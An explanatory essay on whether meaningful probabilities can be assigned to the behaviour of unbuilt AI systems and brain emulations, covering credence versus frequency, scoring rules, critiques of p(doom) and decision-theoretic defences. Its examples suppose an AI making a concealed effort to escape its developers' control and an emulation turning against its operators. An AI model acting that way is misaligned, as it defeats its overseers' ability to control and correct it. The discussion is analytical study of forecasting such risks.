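# Can we assign meaningful probabilities to the behaviour of AI systems and brain emulations that have not been built?

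## What is being asked, and what a probability could mean here

A whole-brain emulation (emulation, for short) is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. AI systems exist, but much of the argument about their dangers concerns systems more capable than any built so far. People still assign probabilities to the behaviour of both. The best known is p(doom), a person's credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though people define the catastrophe differently. People disagree about whether such probabilities mean anything, partly because they leave the question vague.

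If a laboratory made the first emulation of a human brain and ran it a thousand times faster than a biological brain, would the emulation keep cooperating with the people who operate it? If a developer trained an AI system more capable than any now running, would the system act against its developer's instructions?

### Fixing the event

Neither question has an answer yet, because each covers many possible events. We first have to specify the system, how it is made, the environment it runs in, the period of interest, and what behaviour counts.

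Even the word "emulation" is imprecise. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a model built from a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent something plausible, while a true emulation would find the memory trace or report that it has none. The report also counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. A human brain has more than eighty billion neurons, so a "whole brain" model could lack eight billion of them, and a forecast about how a perfect copy would behave might not hold for that model. The forecast also depends on whose brain is copied, whether engineers edit the model after the scan, and whether it has others to interact with.

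The probability depends heavily on the period it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that the emulation has a constant 0.1% chance of turning against its operators in each year it experiences. If it runs at a thousand times human speed, it experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year, and the probability over that calendar year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Two forecasters who agree about the emulation's character could therefore give either 0.1% or 63%, depending on which kind of year they mean.

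The probability depends on which behaviour counts as acting against instructions. An AI system that writes four sentences when told to write three has already done so. If one such lapse in millions of conversations is enough, the probability is close to 1 and a forecast is unnecessary. If the event must be a sustained and concealed effort to escape the developers' control, whether it will happen is an open question. An emulated person who refuses a pointless task is also a borderline case.

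The probability also depends on whether we assume the system gets built. If someone thinks it 30% likely that an emulation will exist by some date, and 10% likely to turn hostile if it does, then their probability that a hostile emulation will exist by that date is 3%. Both 10% and 3% correctly report the same opinion, and people quote such figures without saying whether they assume the system gets built.

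*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many risks of advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", so analysts cannot fully list the harms to which they would assign probabilities. It proposes writing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, then estimating likelihoods and losses as an insurance underwriter would, but it does not claim that this removes the ambiguity. The problem is smaller for the two cases above, where anyone can describe the conduct in question, than for p(doom), which combines the probabilities of routes to catastrophe that nobody has finished listing.

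### Frequency, chance and credence

Once the event is fixed, "probability" can still mean three different things.

A frequency is how often an outcome occurs among repeated, similar cases. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) gives the example of a champagne producer who can treat burst bottles as a fixed cost because a nearly constant share of them burst, even though no one knows which ones will. A physical chance is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as a radium atom's chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. A credence is a person's degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates this with a coin that has already landed and lies covered on someone's wrist. The outcome is settled, so 50% describes the onlooker's ignorance.

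With software, it is easy to confuse credence and chance. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, imagines a program that prints either 1 or 0 by an unknown process. It may compute a digit of pi, in which case the output was already settled, or it may draw on a source of randomness. Either way, a person predicting the output is uncertain and can express that uncertainty as a credence. If that person learns the long-run frequency of 1s, knows nothing else, and regards the runs as interchangeable, their credence that the next run will print 1 has to equal that frequency. Known frequencies and chances therefore constrain credences.

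A system that does not exist has no record from which to calculate a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that, on the simplest frequency theory, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Likewise, the first emulation would have no probability of behaving in a given way before it was run, and only an uninformative 0 or 1 after a single run. Richard von Mises, who defined probability by infinite sequences of trials, accepted this consequence for single cases, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He did not admit that, on his theory, the phrase also has no meaning for a million people, since a million is not an infinite sequence. Anyone who rejects probabilities about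 emulations on von Mises's grounds therefore also has to reject much of what actuaries ordinarily say.

A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of a new event from its frequency in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The choice of class can determine the estimate. A man's probability of reaching 80 depends on whether he is classed with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. An emulation belongs with human beings in general, human beings in isolation, people who suddenly acquire great power, and new kinds of software. We have no reason to expect these classes to yield similar figures.

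A physical chance may exist, but nobody knows its value. If the same stored state, inputs and random seed always produce the same conduct, running an emulation is like computing a digit of pi, and on some accounts of chance the probability of any particular conduct can only be 0 or 1. There might still be real chance earlier in the process, such as in which volunteer the laboratory scans or in the random numbers used to train an AI system. Critics of the idea that single events have chances object that claims about such chances can't be tested, and an event that will happen at most once is the hardest case to test.

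That leaves credence, which is always available because anyone who can state the event can attach a number to it. But a strict subjectivist requires only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change in the proper way with new evidence, and many absurd opinions meet that standard. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives the example of a man who thinks it 50% likely that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. This seems to be a mistake rather than a matter of taste, because the evidence about rooms and animals counts against it. Matolcsi finds no definition of probability that works in full generality, whether based on formal rules for starting beliefs or on betting odds, but still thinks probabilities are useful for "mundane" questions, including when general AI will arrive.

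### Three complaints, and two senses of "unmeasurable"

People who dismiss a figure such as "10% likely to turn on its makers" may be making any of three objections, and each needs its own answer.

The objection that a probability about an unbuilt system is meaningless succeeds if probability is only frequency. It is much weaker if the probability is a credence, meaning a person's degree of confidence, because someone can be 10% confident about an unbuilt machine as easily as about a covered coin.

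Another charge is that the number has a meaning but no evidence behind it, like the 50% for Bigfoot. This is the more serious charge, and the main one that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in their essay against using AI extinction forecasts in policy. Answering it requires examining what evidence there is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice from risk analysis that at least discloses how well supported a probability is. The assessor states, next to the probability, whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful assessment can be labelled "weak", because the label describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the work.

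The remaining complaint is that evidence supports the number but leaves it too rough to use. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an assessor who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. A range that wide can still be useful, depending on the decision. Each precaution has a break-even probability, the probability of harm above which it is worth taking. If that probability is 1%, the assessor's whole range lies above it, and a more precise estimate within the range would not change the decision. If it is 40%, it falls inside the range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether to take the precaution.

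The word "unmeasurable" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that no one has observed the behaviour, which is true of emulated human beings, or that no probability measure represents what anyone knows about the behaviour. The first does not imply the second. Nobody has observed a toss of a newly minted coin, but 1/2 represents most people's knowledge of it quite well. The second claim has to be that every probability function would misrepresent the evidence, either because the evidence fits many of them equally well or because the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. It cannot be that no function satisfies the probability axioms, because for an event that either happens or does not, any number between 0 and 1, together with its complement, satisfies them.

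### Knight and Keynes

Both senses have roots in the economics of the 1920s and 1930s. Knight distinguished probabilities we can calculate in advance, as with a perfect die, from those that rest on statistics, as with fires in buildings. He set both apart from what he called estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works, a decision so nearly unique that no table of similar ones would help. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty", and writers now speak of Knightian uncertainty where they think no single probability is adequate.

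Critics of AI forecasts can find support in Knight, who thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. But he also made concessions that later users of his distinction between risk and uncertainty tend to drop. He thought statistics and estimates differ in degree, since there is probably always some basis of comparison, and he recognised that business people judge how likely their estimates are to be right and act on the answer. He also wrote that the difference between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct in a single case. It matters when many cases are pooled, because pooling lets an insurer turn a measurable hazard into a fixed cost. He doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts a person's entire fortune or life at stake. A decision about the first fast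 emulation might well be one of those exceptions. If so, Knight's distinction explains why nobody could insure against the outcome in the usual way, but it does not give the decision-maker a reason to do without a credence.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as are the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about these matters: "We simply do not know." Writers often quote that sentence without the next one, in which Keynes added that the need to act compels practical people to overlook this "awkward fact" and behave just as they would if they had a proper calculation behind them. He was describing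 this behaviour, with some irony, and the passage leaves open whether it is right.

### How to grade a credence

Even if a credence only reports a state of mind, forecasters can partly judge how good it is in two ways. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and it doesn't guarantee that they are informative. *RCProb* (2026) notes that a machine-learning model can have a small calibration error even when its probabilities are uninformative. Similarly, where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

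A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The average Brier score over many forecasts is the sum of the calibration error and refinement, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines as the average divergence of outcomes from the average outcome on the occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. The rain forecaster who gives the same probability every day scores 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09 if it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores is entirely due to refinement.

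These rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their honest belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. Under Brier's rule, someone who believes q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest, and therefore best, only when p = q.

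The choice of scoring rule matters for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are 4.6 and 9.2. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also finds the logarithmic rule more sensitive than the Brier rule to low-probability forecasts. Two public forecasting sites differ in which they use: Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

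Scoring gives a credence about an unbuilt system some definite content, because it fixes in advance how badly the forecaster will have done under each outcome. This is a fair answer to the complaint that such numbers mean nothing, but it does little to answer the complaint that they lack support. A forecast can't be scored without an outcome, and one outcome is little evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. If nobody ever builds the system, the forecast never gets a score, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score it.

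There are four positions on probabilities of this kind. Some writers hold that they are meaningless, or so close to meaningless that no policy should rest on them. Others answer that anyone deciding whether to build, fund or restrict such a system needs them to compute the expected loss, which is the sum over outcomes of each outcome's probability times its loss. A third group keeps probability but represents a belief by a range or set of values instead of a single one. A fourth would choose by rules that use no probabilities, such as comparing the worst outcome each option could bring.

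## The case that such probabilities are empty

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard published probabilities of human extinction from AI. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, is the most careful version of the case against such numbers. The essay is about extinction, but most of its reasoning applies to any behaviour that nobody has been able to measure.

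They republished the essay with a new introduction in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was publicly controversial. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Inside a laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure like that can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Other people read it as a safety rating, and almost nobody would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Her article also inadvertently shows how easily such a claim changes when people repeat it, since it quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a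 few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they announced an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. But people tend to trust a risk with a number attached, even when the number is a guess, because most probabilities they meet come from some grounded method. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

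### Past cases, theory and judgement

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer has records of accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records it uses, which is accurate enough for its business. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides evidence about what forecasters are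 most unsure of, which is whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

They admit that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct reference class. This weakens their conclusion, because if similarity to past cases comes in degrees, so does the support those cases give, and an extinction estimate then has very weak inductive support instead of none. The verdict may also differ for narrower questions, since there are closer precedents for a new AI model disobeying instructions during a test than for one ending humanity. An emulation is a mixed case, because the person whose brain it copies has a long record of behaviour, but there is no record of anyone living a thousand times faster.

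A forecaster without past cases could still base a probability on a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only thing Holmes cannot predict is which bust contains it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception to the lack of theory about extinction, the impact of a large asteroid. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can also estimate the energy at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe, using nuclear test data and physics to work out how much dust would darken the skies for long enough to destroy the world's agriculture. If impacts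 above that threshold happen independently at an average rate of r per year, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT). At an illustrative rate of one per million years, the probability over a century is about 0.01%.

Counts alone would not be enough. The blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, meaning that the share of attacks with at least x deaths falls as a fixed power of x. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over three powers of ten in death toll, and the extrapolation covers seven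 more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

For AI, nobody has past cases to count or physics from which to calculate a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to deduce how much computing power a human-level AI would need from the number of computations a human brain performs, but they consider the assumptions behind these attempts far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Even a correct answer would not show whether people could control the machine.

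The contrast with asteroids is weaker than it first appears, because the chance that a large asteroid is on course for Earth differs from the chance that it kills everyone. People might deflect it, and as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether they would succeed. A commenter on the essay added that asteroid risk still has a clear baseline if we leave out human action, whereas AI poses no risk at all without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that do as they are told. This shows that an extinction probability is ambiguous until the forecaster says which precautions they are assuming. But forecasters can state those assumptions, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that a probabilistic approach to AI extinction is useless.

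Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that judgement is not an extra source of evidence, because a forecaster's intuition draws on past cases, theory or both. If those have little to offer, intuition has little to offer either, and calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters. They found that the participants' written reasons were the same kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also argue that forecasters cannot point to their past scores, because it would take an impractically large number of forecasts to reveal that someone overestimates very rare events.

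More recent figures show a similar spread. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey from December 2024 in which the middle half of the answers for extinction or extreme disempowerment ran from 1% to 25%. Some respondents may have weighed the evidence better than others, so disagreement does not prove that nobody has good evidence. A result reported by titotal is harder to explain away. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, surveyed 912 college graduates, and their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. These people probably had no settled degree of belief for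 either question to measure, though experts might be steadier. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. Nobody can tell which median is closer to the truth, either.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. They argue that a belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to AI safety, and that people worried about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Other biases could push estimates down. Narayanan and Kapoor find these less persuasive, but they set them aside mainly because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Much of their case depends on this political claim.

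### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that acts on a probability owes people a reason, because it is using power over people who may disagree. In their view, a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. It would mainly burden the people and companies who benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask why they should make the sacrifice. An official who answers "because forecasters say 10%" has to be able to pass on the forecasters' reasons, which is impossible if the forecasters have only a hunch.

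This argument doesn't require the probabilities to be meaningless, or even inaccurate. It would apply to a forecaster whose hunches were excellent but who could not explain them. That helps make sense of why Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay, don't object to extinction forecasting as an academic activity and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which meaningless numbers could not do.

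The principle is hardest to apply when allowing something also endangers people. A government that lets a company build a hazardous system doesn't coerce anyone, but it exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, and they could demand reasons too. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who shares much of the scepticism about these forecasts, told The Irish Times in 2026 that the people bearing most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the principle limits what a state does to people, not everything it fails to prevent. Yet liberal states require makers of aircraft and medicines to show that their products are safe before selling them. Whether AI developers should face the same burden depends partly on how dangerous their systems are, which is disputed.

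The principle also rules out less than it seems to. Under it, a legislature could not justify safety tests solely by citing a probability of extinction, but it could justify them publicly by pointing out that earlier systems had behaved badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about people who multiply such a number by an enormous loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since more than eight billion people are alive. But nobody has measured how much a group of mathematicians would change the probability, so the figure of eight million is no more reliable than the 0.1%. Gowers says he is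 far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk.

### What the sceptics concede

Few of the sceptics think these probabilities are completely empty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for unique events in principle. They describe their objection as empirical, saying that AI extinction forecasts "are extremely unreliable and lack justification", though in theory this could change. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. In 2024 they agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which made the forecast easy to accept but, in their view, of little use for policy.

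In the new introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are addressing the people who receive extinction probabilities, especially policymakers, and want them to recognise that the numbers are not based on a "validated model or method".

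Véliz sounds more dismissive. The Irish Times quotes her book *Prophecy* (2026) as saying that predictions of AI catastrophe "are all over the place because we are clueless". The newspaper reports that nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while the superforecasters gave much lower estimates for this century. Part of the gap must come from the different deadlines and outcomes. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could not judge if we were entirely clueless.

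Her other objection is that attention to forecasts of doom can itself increase the danger, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to anyone who promises safety. This is a good reason to be careful about publishing a probability, but it has no bearing on whether the probability is right.

The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, which cannot work for extinction. Harford notes that people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to improve their reputations. Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people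 would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

Still, Harford sees an advantage in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that uses AI systems to forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. We can observe the smaller disasters and may learn from them about the larger ones. This is similar to estimating the risk of large asteroid impacts by counting small ones, except that no known physical law connects small AI disasters to large ones. titotal adds that a count of deaths from current AI would describe current AI, not the technology people are worried about, which does not exist yet.

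Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, who called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The two remarks are compatible if he means that the evidence is too weak to rule out 10%. But it is presumably also too weak to rule out 3% or 30%, so his remark gives no reason to prefer 10% to those figures. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly scorns the habit of assigning such probabilities without any framework, but warns critics of the industry against dismissing the danger as a scare story.

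### Cowen and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He argues that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He also thinks that arguing about the future at length makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated world could hold together. He supports AI safety work and has funded some of it, but he concludes that "we should take the plunge", because the recent period of relative safety and slow technological change is ending anyway, and holding AI back would not preserve it.

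The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, and that uncertainty would not reassure anyone.

Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and considers three. Cowen might be relying on a low base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a species of human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the new species wiped out the old one every time, for a base rate of about 100%. His prehistory is rough, but the example shows that the lack of a reference class undermines reassuring estimates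 as much as alarming ones.

Cowen also writes that all specific scenarios are unlikely, so he might mean that extinction is one possibility among a hundred and therefore has a chance of about 1%. But the number of possibilities depends on how finely someone divides them. If a hundred scenarios each have a probability of 1% and thirty of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 30%. Cowen might instead think that we should treat a danger as absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, reassured the public that there was no evidence of transmission between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

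Alexander is right about part of Cowen's post. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" and expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and a radical agnostic is not entitled to either opinion. But Alexander doesn't answer Cowen's claim that keeping things as they are is not an option. That claim could be true whatever the probability of extinction, because it is about which choices exist. It doesn't settle how fast to proceed, though, since a society can still slow down changes it can't prevent.

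Alexander's own figure is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. He gave 33% in that post, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander's stated figures range from one in five to one in three. In his reply to Cowen, the support he offers is that he has thought about the question a lot. He also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is a sentence made of invented words, which gives the reader no other information to use, but people can easily apply the same habit to questions they know something about. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows little about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano will not have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years, so he gives an eruption a 5% chance. The scientific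 estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor never say that AI will be fine, so they don't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy in its simple form. But they do say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They might answer that we can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. That is true, but that judgement also needs evidence, and it faces the same shortage of past cases. The commenter also asked why governments should look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and not also for policies that help if it is high. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to a later paper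 by the pair, similarly disputes that anyone can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats the lack of confidence as itself a reason to act. It argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving, the risk is credible enough to justify precautions and urgent research. This argument still uses a probability, but it is the probability that such a technology will be developed, an event closer to the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to forecast than to extinction.

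Forecasters who answered the 2024 essay defended numbers as a way of communicating. People disagree widely about what phrases like "very unlikely" mean, and "negligible" is no clearer. Numbers also let us check whether a person's opinions are consistent. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These opinions conflict, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the probability of extinction, which is ten times their original estimate. We couldn't have found this conflict if they had said only "almost certainly not" and "I'd be more worried".

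This is a real use for a number that has no reference class, but consistency doesn't make the number accurate, as the Bigfoot example showed. As evidence of accuracy, the forecasters cite questions like the one on Metaculus about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while commentators were still publishing articles predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had a near deadline and new evidence every week, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

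Valentine (2026) writes from within the community where p(doom) estimates are common. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, which appeared after the essay was republished, doesn't mention Narayanan and Kapoor but grants much of what they say about the effect of these numbers. When an employee of an AI laboratory gives a 20% chance of extinction, people in that community hear a report of the employee's state of mind, but most other people hear an expert's finding, because the probabilities they usually meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. Valentine compares the employee to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests saying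 that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about the background assumptions before giving the number. He admits that this warning usually gets lost when others quote the number.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a reference class or theory that would lead people with different starting opinions to similar probabilities of extinction, and none of these replies supplies one. Their objection that the published figures lack evidence therefore still stands, and it applies equally to anyone who treats the risk as close to zero. The objection doesn't show that the figures are meaningless, and they don't claim that it does. Whether the figures are too rough to use depends on the break-even probability of each precaution, which they don't calculate for any of the policies they oppose.

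## The case that decisions require probabilities

A government deciding whether to require safety tests for a new kind of AI system cannot avoid the choice by waiting for better evidence, because developers carry on without the tests while it waits. Defenders of probabilities argue that anyone who makes such a choice already acts as if the danger had some probability, and that it is better to state that probability so that other people can examine it.

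### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, so that the expected loss is pL. A precaution costs C, whether or not the harm would have happened, and removes a fraction r of the risk. With the precaution, the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL. This is less than pL when C is less than rpL, so the precaution pays when

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If C is 1, L is 1,000 in the same units and r is 0.1, it is 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The precaution is worth taking at 3%, where it prevents an expected loss of 3, more than C, but not at 0.38%, where it prevents an expected loss of only 0.38.

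These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but the difference matters only for precautions whose break-even probability lies between them. Both groups should favour a precaution that costs 0.01, which breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, and reject one that costs 50, which breaks even at 50%. A government can therefore settle some policies with estimates that nobody would accept as measurements. It can't settle the original case with an estimate of "between 0.5% and 2%", because the break-even probability of 1% falls inside that range.

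An error close to the threshold does little harm, though. Taking the precaution when p should have been 0.9% wastes 0.1, while declining it when p should have been 3% gives up a net gain of 2. A rough estimate is most troublesome when its range is wide and includes the threshold, because the mistake could then be large.

The other inputs can be just as uncertain as p. If safety tests would remove only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and even the experts' estimate is too low to justify the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. If so, r is negative and no value of p justifies the restrictions. Nobody has measured r either, and two people who appear to disagree about the probability of catastrophe may instead disagree about r.

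A government that accepts these values of C, r and L and still declines the precaution is acting as if p were below 1%, even if it says that nobody can give a probability. We can infer only that upper limit from one decision, and the government may have had reasons the formula leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. We could include the loss of freedom in C, which would raise the break-even probability, but officials would still owe people an explanation of where p came from.

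### Betting and sure loss

The claim that people act "as if" a probability held needs some justification, since their choices might not fit any probability at all. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti independently connected degrees of belief with bets. Roughly, a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If those prices break the rules of probability, someone else can offer the person a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together guarantee a loss.

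Suppose someone is 60% confident that the first emulation will obey its operators for a year, and 50% confident that it won't. They will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it obeys and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. They have then spent $110 and will receive $100 whatever the emulation does. If they were instead 60% and 30% confident, they would sell both tickets for a total of $90 and pay out $100. They avoid a sure loss only if the two percentages add up to 100%.

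De Finetti extended the argument to conditional probabilities by using bets that are off, with the price refunded, if the condition fails. This matters for systems that may never exist. Take the person who thinks it 30% likely that an emulation will exist by some date, and 10% likely that it will turn hostile if it does. Suppose they also give 5%, instead of 3%, to the existence of a hostile emulation by that date. They should accept all three of these trades:

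- They pay $5 for a ticket worth $100 if a hostile emulation exists by then.
- They sell for $10 a ticket worth $100 if the emulation is hostile, and refund the $10 if nobody builds one.
- They sell for $3 a ticket worth $10 if anyone builds an emulation.

If nobody builds an emulation, they lose $5 on the first ticket, refund the $10 and keep the $3, for a net loss of $2. If an emulation exists and is friendly, they take in $13 and pay out $15, so they also lose $2. If it is hostile, the two $100 payments cancel and they again lose $2.

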